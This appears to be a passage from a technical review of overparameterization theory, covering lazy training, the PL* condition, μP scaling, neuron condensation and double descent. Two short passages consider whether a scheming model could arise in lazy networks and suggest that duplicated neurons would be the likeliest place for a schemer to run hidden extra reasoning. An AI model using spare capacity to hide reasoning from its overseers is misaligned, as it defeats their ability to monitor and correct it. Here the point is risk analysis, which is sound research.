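| Zou and Gu | Deep, ReLU | n⁸ neurons per layer | 4 × 10³⁷ |
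| Du and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | n⁶ neurons | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | One hidden layer, ReLU | n⁴/d² parameters | 660 billion |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | One hidden layer, smooth | n² parameters | 2.5 billion |
| Kawaguchi and Huang | Deep, smooth | 10n parameters | 500,000 |

Kawaguchi and Huang compare such figures with the size of PreActResNet18, a common image-recognition network with 11,169,994 parameters. It reached 100% training accuracy on every dataset they tried, including 50,000 images of pure noise with random labels. The n² bound would require about 220 times as many parameters, and the older bounds would require more than any physical computer could hold.

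Setting the other factors to 1 also makes the older bounds look smaller than they are. The two deep-network bounds contain the twelfth power of the number of layers, which for 18 layers multiplies them by about 10¹⁵. The bound of Du and colleagues contains λ₀, which is at most ½ and may be tiny. Zou and Gu show that when this bound is written in terms of the smallest distance between two inputs, it becomes n¹⁴, compared with n⁸ for their own method.

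Only Kawaguchi and Huang's bound is below the size of the real network, but their proof sets the step size to zero for every layer except the last, so the hidden layers stay random. If the last hidden layer has at least n neurons, its outputs on the n examples are almost certainly linearly independent, so some set of output weights fits every label. Finding those weights is a convex problem, which has no poor local minima. The result settles how many parameters a gradient method needs in principle, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training succeeds when it updates every layer.

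Easier labels reduce the requirement further. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Ji and Telgarsky needed a width that grows only with powers of the logarithm of n, for one hidden layer and a standard classification loss. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) attributes a similar result for deep networks to Chen and colleagues, who assume a clear gap, or margin, between the classes. Both results are consistent with Kawaguchi and Huang's lower limit, which applies to fitting arbitrary labels.

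### What recent work has revised

For squared loss and arbitrary labels, the constants in these bounds are as discouraging as the powers. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, wrote the whole proof for one hidden layer in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem holds, and its width conditions are explicit. For 16 training examples with eight input values each, it requires at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ neurons. Almost all of that width serves to keep the kernel from drifting during training. Making the kernel start close to its infinite-width value takes only about 2 × 10⁸ neurons.

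Training was also much faster than predicted. In *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, Marreddy and Liu (2026) trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The loss fell quickly, while the classical bound, which uses only the smallest eigenvalue, stayed almost flat.

The classical bound assumes the worst case, in which the errors lie entirely along the slowest eigenvector. In the two-input example, that would mean that two nearly identical inputs have opposite labels. Real data rarely look like this. Marreddy and Liu found that, apart from the largest few eigenvalues, the squared component of the labels along an eigenvector is roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue. They prove this for a pair of very similar inputs whose labels are also similar. The squared components of the errors are roughly proportional to the eigenvalues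 themselves, which predicts a loss after t steps of size η that is proportional to

Σ λᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ

This curve closely matches the measured one. Random labels would have no such alignment, so much more of their error would lie in the slow directions.

Other recent proofs drop the requirement that weights stay near their initial values. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) requires only one very wide block, near the output, and the other layers can be narrow. But it guarantees only that training gets close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and the network may not fit the data perfectly there. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* proves exponential convergence at a fixed finite width, but for a method that rescales the gradient at each step, not for plain gradient descent.

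### A slope wherever there is loss

The kernel does not have to stay constant for training to reach zero loss. Liu, Zhu and Belkin, in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020), identify a weaker property that is enough. They call it the PL* condition, after the mathematicians Polyak and Łojasiewicz. A loss L satisfies it with constant μ > 0 in some region if everywhere in that region

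½ ‖∇L‖² ≥ μ L

where ∇L is the gradient. The gradient can then vanish only where the loss is zero, which rules out poor local minima and saddle points. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², which is at least 2μL, so it decays exponentially. Liu and colleagues prove that if the condition holds throughout a ball around the starting point with a radius of order 1/μ, the ball contains a perfect solution and gradient descent reaches it.

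For squared loss, ‖∇L‖² = rᵀKr, which is at least λ‖r‖² = 2λL, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. The condition therefore holds with μ = λ. The kernel can change by any amount, provided its smallest eigenvalue stays bounded away from zero.

A model with two weights and one training example illustrates such a landscape. Let the output be w₁w₂ and the label 1. The kernel is a single number, w₁² + w₂², which is zero only at the origin. The origin is a saddle point with a loss of ½, and PL* holds everywhere outside a small circle around it. The loss is zero along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Because this curve bends, the loss is not convex around it. For example, (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give zero loss, but the point halfway between them does not.

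Larger systems behave similarly. With p parameters and n < p examples, the perfect solutions typically form a curved surface of dimension p − n. The places where the smallest eigenvalue is zero typically have p − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the whole space, so these places take up a smaller share of the space as the number of surplus parameters grows. This argument only counts dimensions, but for wide networks, Liu and colleagues prove that PL* holds in a ball around the random start. Their proof covers networks with a nonlinear function after the last layer, whose kernel is generally not close to constant.

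When a network has fewer parameters than examples, the smallest eigenvalue is always zero, and PL* cannot hold for every set of labels. This is consistent with the student networks that got stuck in poor minima when learning from teacher networks. Their loss was averaged over all possible inputs, which is like having infinitely many examples.

Liu and colleagues suggest that large language models fall in between, since they have billions of parameters but comparable amounts of training data. They conjecture that PL* may hold while the loss is above some threshold, with local minima only below it. Training that stops before the loss reaches that threshold would then be unaffected by the lack of a perfect fit.

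### Output scale and lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that the scale of a model's output matters more than its width in keeping the weights near their start, although the proofs for wide networks suggest that width is responsible. They call training lazy when the model behaves throughout like its linear approximation around the starting point. Multiplying the output by a large enough number α makes almost any model lazy if its initial output is near zero.

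The two-weight model is a good illustration because it has no width. Its output is now α·w₁w₂, and training starts at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, where the output is zero. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² equal to 1, so training ends where this curve meets w₁w₂ = 1/α.

- With α = 1, training ends at about (1.27, 0.79), and the kernel has grown by 124%.
- With α = 100, training ends at about (1.00005, 0.01), and the kernel has grown by 0.02%.

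In the second case, a tiny change in w₂ is enough to fit the label, and training stops before the curvature of the model matters.

The general criterion compares how far the output has to change with how quickly the gradients change along the way. Training is lazy when

‖h(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1, where h(w₀) is the model's initial output, y is the target, and Dh and D²h are the first and second derivatives of the output. In the two-weight model this quantity is exactly 1/α.

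A wide network with one hidden layer becomes lazy only if its output is scaled in a particular way. If the sum over the m neurons is multiplied by 1/√m, as in the network of Du and colleagues, the criterion shrinks like 1/√m and wide networks become lazy. If the sum is multiplied by 1/m, moving each neuron by 1/√m changes the output by only 1/√m. To change the output by a fixed amount, each neuron has to move by an amount that does not shrink with width, so the network does not become lazy as it gets wider. Maximal update parameterization applies a similar idea to the layers of deep networks.

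Chizat and colleagues compared the two factors by training student networks of different widths to match a three-neuron teacher network with 100 input values. With 1/√m, the error on new data grew as the students became wider, while with 1/m it stayed close to zero. Larger initial weights also made training lazy and worsened results on new data, even at a fixed width of 50 neurons.

### How lazy convolutional networks perform

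To test laziness on a more realistic task, Chizat and colleagues trained the convolutional network VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 at values of α from 1, the ordinary setting, to 10 million. As α increased, accuracy dropped substantially and then levelled off. They also trained versions of VGG-11 and ResNet-18 with eight and seven times as many channels per layer, respectively, and checked that in the lazy networks essentially every hidden neuron responded to the same inputs after training as before.

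| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks also did worse than two older methods that learn no internal features, which reached 82.3% and 84.2%. Chizat and colleagues conclude that lazy training probably doesn't explain the success of deep learning, and that wide networks that perform well are far from the lazy regime.

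The gap of about 30 percentage points probably overstates the effect of laziness itself. The lazy networks got only 55–61% of their training images right, although they had more than enough parameters to fit them all. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some kernel eigenvalues are so small that training makes almost no progress in the corresponding directions. Other researchers avoided this problem with a specially designed lazy network, which reached 77.4% accuracy. The ordinary networks still did much better, but unlike this one, they were also trained on artificially varied copies of the images. Some of the remaining gap presumably exists because lazy networks cannot learn new features.

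### Where a lazy network keeps its surplus

A lazy network can have an enormous number of surplus parameters, but each neuron contributes a little to the fit, so the surplus is not a separate group of unused neurons. In Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's setting, with n training examples, the weights as a whole move a distance of order √n, while their initial size is at least of order n. Ignoring constants, the weights change by less than half a percent for 50,000 examples.

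This surplus is mostly redundant computation. Zhu's version of the network starts with pairs of neurons whose outputs cancel, so the final output comes entirely from training. Deleting a random half of the pairs from a very wide network of this kind would roughly halve its output, and doubling the remaining output weights would roughly restore it.

The unused capacity consists of directions in parameter space. If PreActResNet18 were lazy, fitting ten outputs on 50,000 images would constrain at most 500,000 of its 11.2 million dimensions. Small movements of the weights along the remaining directions, of which there are more than 10.6 million, would not change the training outputs. Each of these directions can involve weights throughout the network.

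*Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) shows that in a linear model, gradient descent converges to the exact fit to the training data closest to its starting point, and that under suitable conditions a nonlinear model ends up nearly as close. In the linear case, the weights do not move along directions that leave the training outputs unchanged, so their random initial components along those directions remain after training. Weight decay would slowly erase these components, but the proofs for lazy networks omit weight decay.

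This makes a schemer unlikely to develop in a lazy network. Multi-step reasoning normally requires some layers to compute intermediate results that later layers use. In a lazy network, the hidden layers compute almost the same features after training as they did at random initialization, so training can only recombine those features. The spare directions don't remove this limit, which also applies to the multi-step reasoning that a capable model needs for its ordinary work. A model capable enough to scheme must therefore have learned features of its own, and how much room it has left depends on how feature learning uses the extra width.

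## Wide networks that learn features

Lazy training results from how a network's output is scaled, so even an extremely wide network can learn features with a different scaling. The theory of such networks describes a layer by the distribution of its neurons, which also helps explain what surplus neurons do.

### Training as the movement of a distribution

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer whose output is the average over m neurons:

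f(x) = (1/m) · [σ(x; θ₁) + … + σ(x; θₘ)]

Here θᵢ contains all the weights of neuron i, including its outgoing weight. With squared error, the expected loss is

constant + (2/m) Σᵢ V(θᵢ) + (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ)

V is low for a neuron whose output matches the labels well, and U is high for two neurons with similar outputs. The neurons therefore behave like particles in a gas, where V pulls each neuron towards parameter values that help it match the labels and U pushes neurons with similar outputs apart.

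Both sums depend only on how the neurons are distributed over the possible values of θ. In the infinite-width limit, called the mean-field limit, this distribution is smooth, and a differential equation that doesn't involve the number of neurons describes how it changes during training. Mei and colleagues prove that finite networks follow this equation closely if the training steps are small and the width m is much larger than the number of weights per neuron. Beyond that width, extra neurons leave the loss landscape essentially unchanged. The lowest loss a network of width m can reach is within order 1/m of the infinite-width optimum.

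The loss is a convex function of the distribution, but training can still get stuck. Neurons move continuously, so they cannot jump between regions even if that would lower the loss. Mei and colleagues prove that training with weight decay and some noise added to each step converges to a near-optimal distribution in a number of steps that does not depend on m.

They tested the equation on a network with 800 neurons and 40 input values, which learned to distinguish two clouds of points with the same centre but different spreads. The equation correctly predicted how the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors changed during training. For some spreads, the best distribution covers a sphere evenly, so every direction is equally useful.

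The lazy networks of Du and colleagues multiply the sum by 1/√m instead of 1/m, so their neurons barely need to move. Mean-field training also multiplies the learning rate (the step size of gradient descent) by m, so each neuron can move a distance that does not depend on width.

A higher learning rate would not make the lazy network learn features. If each neuron moved by about 1, the output would change by about √m, which grows without limit as the width m increases. Chizat and colleagues show that for a general scaling factor α(m), training becomes lazy whenever m·α(m) grows without limit, so 1/m is the borderline case.

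### Which infinitely wide networks learn features

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) extended this comparison to deep networks. It considered every training recipe in which the initial weights, the learning rate and a constant multiplier for each layer scale as fixed powers of the width. As the width increases, the activations or the output grow without bound in some of these recipes, while in others training stops changing the function.

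Yang and Hu prove that each remaining recipe has exactly one of two limits. Either the features in the last hidden layer keep changing by a substantial amount, or the network follows the lazy equation with a fixed kernel. If the features change by an amount proportional to m⁻ʳ, the network learns features when r = 0 and is lazy when r > 0. The 1/√m scaling gives r = ½ and the mean-field scaling gives r = 0.

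The default settings of common software also lead to a lazy limit. With these settings, the output diverges unless the learning rate shrinks like 1/m, which makes r equal ½. The theorem describes infinite width after a fixed number of steps, so it does not mean that ordinary networks are lazy. Its proof covers tanh and a smooth approximation of ReLU.

The distinction matters when a model is pretrained on one task and then adapted to another. A network in the lazy limit keeps its random initial features, so pretraining contributes nothing to the new task. Yang and Hu illustrate this with word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words. In the lazy limit, the embeddings of American cities and states were essentially random. In networks that learned features, the embeddings of cities separated from those of states, and the separation became clearer as width increased.

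### Scaling a network from width 256 to width 4,096

Yang and Hu also identify the only stable recipe in which every layer learns as much as it can without anything blowing up. They call it the maximal update parameterization, or μP. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) extends it to Adam, the optimizer that most language models use, and gives these rules for a network of width m:

| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate, gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
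|---|---|---|---|
| From the input to the first layer | constant | proportional to m | constant |
| Between hidden layers | proportional to 1/m | constant | proportional to 1/m |
| From the last layer to the output | proportional to 1/m² | proportional to 1/m | proportional to 1/m |

The default settings use one learning rate for all layers and an initial variance of 1/m for the output weights.

The rules for hidden weights follow from how random and learned weights add up. Suppose the activations have a size of about 1, and set unknown constants to 1. At width 256, the initial hidden weights have a standard deviation of 1/16. Each unit adds up 256 terms with random signs, so its total has a size of about √256 × 1/16 = 1. At width 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, and the total again has a size of about √4,096 × 1/64 = 1.

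Adam's first step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, in whichever direction lowers the loss, so the changes to a unit's terms all push its total the same way instead of partly canceling as random changes would. If the learning rate is 0.001, the total changes by about 256 × 0.001 = 0.26 at width 256, but by 4.1 at width 4,096, which would outweigh the unit's initial value. Dividing the learning rate by 16, to 0.0000625, brings the change at the larger width back to 0.26.

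Lowering the learning rate to 0.0000625 for every layer would make the word embeddings learn 16 times too slowly. Each embedding connects to a single active input, so its update does not add up over 4,096 terms. A single learning rate therefore cannot suit every layer of a very wide network.

Individual hidden weights change less in the wide network. The first step moves a typical weight by 1.6% of its initial size at width 256 and by 0.4% at width 4,096. The features still change by the same amount because the small weight changes are coordinated. Small relative weight changes therefore don't prove that a network is lazy.

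Under μP, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as width grows, apart from the factors in the table. Developers can therefore tune a small network and reuse its settings in a large one, a method called hyperparameter transfer. *Tensor Programs V* did this for a version of the language model GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The experimenters tuned a version with width 256 and about 40 million parameters, using 7% as much compute as training the large model took. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model with the original settings, and performed about as well overall as a published model twice its size. Better tuning may explain only part of this gain, since the two 6.7-billion-parameter models also differed in their attention mechanism and numerical precision. Settings that control overfitting, such as weight decay, did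 not transfer reliably.

*Tensor Programs V* points out that it is puzzling that learning-rate transfer is useful at all. The best learning rate must stop changing by width 256, but the learned function must keep improving between widths 256 and 4,096, or there would be no reason to train the larger model. Both conditions held in these experiments, so the extra width improved the learned function.

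### A task that needs fewer examples with feature learning

Suppose each input consists of d values that are +1 or −1, and the label is the XOR of two of them, −x₁x₂. The network has to learn which two matter. Lazy training, like kernel methods in general, needs on the order of d² examples. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proves that ordinary training of both layers of a ReLU network needs only about d examples, times a power of log d. For d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a thousand examples instead of a million.

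The gap arises because the lazy kernel treats all pairs of inputs alike. With 1,000 inputs, there are 499,500 pairs, and the kernel cannot concentrate on one of them. Glasgow shows that a network that learns features can concentrate on the relevant pair in two phases. At first, the output is close to zero, so the neurons barely influence each other, and in many of them the weights on the two relevant inputs grow exponentially. By the second phase, these neurons have large outgoing weights, which make their incoming weights grow even faster, and the neurons outgrow the rest.

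Because of this amplification, only a small fraction of the neurons has to find the relevant inputs. Glasgow's theorem requires a width that grows only like a power of log d. For networks with a quadratic activation, *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) finds that 20 neurons are enough for any number of inputs.

The gap can be larger with three relevant inputs, where methods with fixed features can need at least d³ examples. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) shows that mean-field training needs only about d examples if the network can pick up the relevant inputs one at a time, as in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The network can't do this when the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone. Glasgow cites a conjecture that ordinary training would need about d² examples for that target, which is still fewer than d³.

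### How much width real tasks use

The mean-field theory predicts that sufficiently wide networks all learn the same function in the same way. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* by training networks of different widths on images and text with μP. The networks' losses, predictions on individual inputs and internal representations all became more similar as width grew. The table gives the approximate width beyond which a further increase made little difference.

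| Dataset | Length of training | Width |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | Four passes | 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | One pass | 4,000 |

Networks of different widths perform similarly early in training, but the narrower ones later do worse. The width beyond which further widening stops helping therefore increases with training length as well as task difficulty. Current language models train on far more text than Wikitext-103 contains, so they would probably still benefit from widths above 4,000.

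Part of the benefit of width comes from averaging out noise. The function a network learns depends on its random starting weights, and Vyas and colleagues found that the resulting variance is inversely proportional to width. Going from width 256 to 4,096 should therefore cut the variance by a factor of 16, as would averaging the outputs of 16 separately trained networks of width 256.

Vyas and colleagues found that a large ensemble of narrow networks performs worse than one wide network, so noise is not their only problem. Averaging removed only a small part of the gap between narrow and wide networks, and the part that remained was larger on harder tasks. They traced this remaining gap to the tangent kernel. Its eigenvalues were nearly the same at every width, but in narrower networks more of the task lay along the directions that networks learn slowly.

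### Where wider stops helping

For a given task and training length, widening a network helps less once it is close to its infinite-width limit. Vyas and colleagues found that the training loss on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 follows a power law in width, C·m^(−β) + D, with an exponent β that depends on the task. Each doubling of width removes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap between the loss and D, so the gains shrink but never reach zero.

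Extra width can also hurt performance. When Vyas and colleagues trained repeatedly on 50,000 images, half of them with wrong labels, some ensembles of narrower networks outperformed ensembles of wider ones. With the default parameterization, wider networks can do worse even on clean data, because a learning rate that suits a narrow network is too high for a wide one. *Tensor Programs V* found that wider networks almost never did worse under μP. In a four-layer language model with widths from 256 to 32,768, wider versions matched or beat narrower ones at nearly every point in training, although each width was trained only once.

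Developers with a fixed budget also have to weigh width against depth. A transformer of width N with L layers has about 12N²L parameters, not counting its embeddings, so at a fixed size, doubling the width leaves only a quarter of the layers. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, measured the best trade-off in language models with up to 1.5 billion such parameters. The best ratio of width to depth rose with size:

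| Parameters | Best width | Best depth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 512 | 16 | 32 |
| 300 million | 1,024 | 24 | 43 |
| 1.5 billion | 1,984 | 32 | 62 |

An influential earlier study had recommended a width-to-depth ratio of about 100. Dey and colleagues argue that this study put deep models at a disadvantage, because the best learning rate under its parameterization changed with depth. Their method, CompleteP, combines μP with a rule for depth. It multiplies each layer's output by a factor proportional to 1/L, where L is the number of layers, before adding it to the transformer's running total. The learning rate then transferred between models with 2 and 128 layers. At 1.5 billion parameters, CompleteP reached the same loss as μP with 11.8% less computation in a model with the best shape, and with 34.4% less in a model with 179 layers.

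The main alternative, a factor proportional to 1/√L, brings back laziness in a different form. As depth grows, each layer's contribution becomes almost linear in the changes to its own weights, even though the features of the whole network keep changing. In the experiments, this factor did worse than plain μP.

With CompleteP, a model's shape has little effect on its loss over a wide range. At 1.5 billion parameters, a width-to-depth ratio of about 12 raises the loss by no more than 1%. The extreme model, with 179 layers and a width of 832, had a loss about 2% higher than the best shape (2.330 compared with 2.286), but it has more than five times as many layers in which to carry out serial steps. Deep models respond more slowly, which gives wide ones a practical advantage.

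### When neurons condense

On small tasks, many neurons end up computing the same thing. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) uses the term condensation for the tendency of neurons in a layer to form groups with similar outputs during training. ReLU neurons whose incoming weights point in exactly the same direction are equivalent to a single neuron, even if the weights differ in magnitude.

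*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) follows the process in a network with 200 ReLU neurons, a single input and four training examples. The network fits the examples early on, while its neurons still point in many directions. The range of directions then begins to narrow. The neurons converge onto a few shared directions, roughly exponentially, only after their sizes have nearly stabilized. The learned function still changes visibly between epoch 16,000 and epoch 80,000, long after the loss on the data has dropped.

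Weight decay can cause this because sharing directions reduces the total weight needed. Take two neurons that are active on the same training inputs, with outgoing weights of 1 and incoming weight vectors of length 1 that are 60° apart. A single neuron whose incoming weights are the sum of the two vectors gives the same outputs on those inputs. The sum has length √3, or about 1.73, while the lengths of the two separate vectors add up to 2. Once the incoming and outgoing weights are rescaled to balance each other, the weight decay penalty is proportional to these lengths, so merging the directions lowers it by about 13%. The penalty is the same if both neurons remain and share the new direction, so weight decay aligns them without removing either one.

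Small starting weights can also lead neurons to useful directions. When Chizat and colleagues trained networks to match a three-neuron teacher network, one with small initial weights found the teacher's directions, while a lazy network with large initial weights fitted the same data without finding them. Zhou (2024) proves in *Optimization Dynamics in Mildly Overparametrized Models* that student neurons align with the teacher's directions by the end of training, provided the loss has first fallen below a threshold. One version of the proof requires positive outgoing weights, and another drops this requirement but uses weight decay.

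Condensed neurons are redundant, and merging them reverses neuron splitting. *Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation* (2024) merged condensed neurons to shrink a network for simulating combustion, and the smaller network's predictions stayed accurate.

### Copies, finer resolution or unused room

Extra neurons duplicate existing ones if the distribution that training approaches consists of a few separate directions, as in the network with four training examples. If the distribution instead covers a continuous range, as on the sphere in the example by Mei and colleagues, extra neurons represent it at a finer resolution.

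Language models at the widths in these experiments do not seem to consist mostly of copied neurons. Exact copies would not lower the loss, yet wider models kept improving, and ensembles of narrow networks could not match them. The evidence fits better with wider models representing the same features at finer resolution, though they may also have learned features that the narrower ones lacked. Some condensation could still occur in either case, because a falling loss shows only that some of the added neurons are useful.

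Unused capacity is easier to find in the weight matrices than among the neurons. In plain gradient descent, the update from one example to a hidden weight matrix is the outer product of the incoming activations and the error signals. It therefore has rank one and changes how the layer responds to only one combination of its inputs. After 100 such updates, the total change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a rank of at most 100, out of a possible 4,096.

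In linear networks, low rank limits the useful width throughout training. Yang and Hu prove that an infinitely wide linear μP network with one hidden layer, d inputs and k outputs trains exactly like a network with d + k hidden units and a particular initialization. With ten inputs and one output, any hidden units beyond 11 are surplus. The rank argument does not limit the useful width of language models in this way, because they train on far more tokens than any of their matrices has rows. Adam also rescales each weight's update separately, so even an update from one example can have a higher rank than its gradient.

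Copied neurons would be the most promising place for a schemer to run extra reasoning, because training could in principle move their work onto fewer neurons, freeing the rest. Taking over neurons that provide finer resolution would raise the loss, though by less in wider networks.

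## Double descent and generalization with surplus parameters

A network wide enough to fit random labels can also fit the errors and chance patterns in its real training data. Classical statistics predicts that such a network will do badly on new data. This prediction comes from splitting a model's expected squared error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of models trained on many different training sets. Variance is how much the individual models' predictions vary around that average. A model that is too small cannot represent the right answer, so its bias is high. A large model can represent it but also fits the noise in its training set, so its variance is high. As models grow, the error should therefore fall and then rise, tracing a U. According to one standard textbook, "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training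 data".

### A second descent past the interpolation threshold

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed that the U-shaped curve of test error is often only the left half of a longer curve. They took a network with one hidden layer, left its incoming weights random, and trained only the output weights on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. With few hidden units, the test error followed the U. It peaked at 10,000 units, the interpolation threshold, where the network first fit every training image exactly but could not classify new ones. Beyond that point the error fell again, dropping below the bottom of the U, and was lowest for the infinitely wide network. They named this pattern double descent.

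An ordinary network with both layers trained produced a similar curve. With 4,000 images and ten classes, the threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. This is one parameter for each combination of image and class.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces the peak back at least to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989. Belkin and colleagues suggest that most statisticians missed it because they worked with a small, fixed set of features, or with methods that prevent an exact fit.

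### Which exact fit gradient descent finds

Past the threshold, infinitely many settings of the parameters fit the training data, so the test error depends on which one training finds. In linear regression, gradient descent ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point. Suppose the only training example has two features, both equal to 1, and a label of 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit it. The gradient changes both weights by the same amount, so gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). This is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2021) gives a short proof that gradient descent starting from zero converges to the minimum-norm solution for any number of examples and features.

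Extra features allow this solution to have a shorter weight vector. To produce an output of 2 from one feature equal to 1, the weight has to be 2, and its square is 4. With two such features, each weight can be 1, and the squares add up to 2. With ten, each can be 0.2, and the squares add up to 0.4. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a curve through ten points with random ReLU features. Going from 40 features to 4,000 reduced the suitably scaled length of the weight vector from about 695 to 159, and the curve between the points became visibly smoother.

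### The linear case in numbers

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out the test error of the minimum-norm solution. In their simplest model, each of n examples has p features, which are independent and have variance 1 (statisticians call such features isotropic). The label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ². The true weights have a total squared length of r². If n and p are both large and γ = p/n, the error is

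σ² · γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

r² · (1 − 1/γ) + σ² · 1/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

This is the mean squared difference between the model's prediction and the noiseless right answer, so it excludes the noise in new labels, which no model could predict. Below the threshold, the error is all variance. Above it, the r² term is the bias. The n examples give information about the true weights in only n of p directions, so the solution misses a share 1 − n/p of the weights' squared length.

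The table uses r² = 5 and σ² = 1. A model that always outputs zero has an error of 5. The last column is for a variant in which the model lacks some of the relevant features.

| Parameters per example | Bias | Variance | Error | Error with missing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
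| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The peak comes from the variance, as an example with a single training point shows. With one normally distributed feature x, fitting the label exactly turns its noise ε into an error of ε/x in the weight. Sometimes x is close to zero, which makes the error so large that its average square is infinite. With p features, the squared error in the weights is ε² divided by the sum of the squared features, and that sum is rarely close to zero when p is large. The average squared error is σ²/(p − 2), which equals σ² for three features and σ²/8 for ten.

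When the number of parameters p is close to the number of training examples n, some weighted combination of the training inputs almost cancels out, and the weights have to be very large to reproduce the noise in the same combination of labels. Adding features beyond this point makes such near-cancellations rare. When p is well below n, the model does not have to fit the noise exactly, and much of it averages out.

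*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that double descent is consistent with the bias-variance decomposition. The classical account was wrong only in assuming that variance keeps growing with the number of parameters.

### When the large side wins

In the model with all features present, error is never lowest with more parameters than examples. Past the threshold, the lowest error is about 3.5, at 1.8 parameters per example, compared with 1.0 at 0.5 parameters per example and even less at smaller ratios. As the ratio grows beyond 1.8, the error rises towards 5, because the solution captures a smaller and smaller share of the true weights and approaches a model that always outputs zero.

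This is partly a product of the set-up. The label depends on every feature, and the total signal r² is the same for every p, so adding features spreads the same signal over more unknown weights. This makes the problem harder without supplying any missing information. In practice, the task stays fixed when developers enlarge a network, and the larger network can represent more of it.

Hastie and colleagues model this with labels that depend on many features, of which the model receives only the first p. The missing features act as additional noise, which decreases with each added feature. The last column of the table assumes that the missing share of the signal is (1 + γ)^(−1.5). In that column, the peak is almost three times as high. The lowest error below the threshold is 4.9, barely better than always predicting zero. Above the threshold, the lowest is 4.3, at about 3.5 parameters per example,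 and the error rises again beyond that ratio.

In a third variant, the label depends on a few underlying variables, 20 in the simulations, and each feature is a noisy measurement of a mixture of these variables. A thousand measurements of 20 variables average out more noise than a hundred do, so the error keeps falling as the number of features grows from the threshold to infinity. This is the behaviour that most resembles that of neural networks.

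Thus, even in linear regression, whether surplus parameters help depends on what they add to the model. These results apply directly only to lazy networks, whose features stay fixed. Hastie and colleagues warn that learning the features could change the results significantly. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that a complete account for deep networks is still missing.

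### Deep networks near the threshold

For deep networks, the evidence is mainly experimental. The number of parameters alone does not determine when a deep network fits its training data, so Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, located the threshold using the effective model complexity of the training procedure. They defined this as the largest number of examples on which the procedure's average training error is at most ε, with ε set to 0.1 in practice. It depends on the network's size, how long training lasts and how hard the labels are to fit.

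In "Deep Double Descent", Nakkiran et al. hypothesize that anything that raises the effective model complexity lowers the test error, as long as the complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples. When the two are close, raising the complexity may increase the test error. They acknowledge that the hypothesis is loose, because they cannot say how wide this critical region is or what determines its width.

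Many of their experiments used versions of the image-recognition network ResNet18 with different widths, up to the standard 64 channels in the first layer. They trained each network for 4,000 passes through the data without weight decay. To add label noise, they gave a fixed share of the training images random wrong labels and kept those labels throughout training.

On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, test error levelled off around the threshold and then continued to fall. Adding wrong labels turned this plateau into a peak, which moved to wider networks as the share of wrong labels grew, because wrong labels take more capacity to fit. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a peak appeared even without added wrong labels. Training on artificially varied copies of the images, which are also harder to fit, moved the peak to larger networks too.

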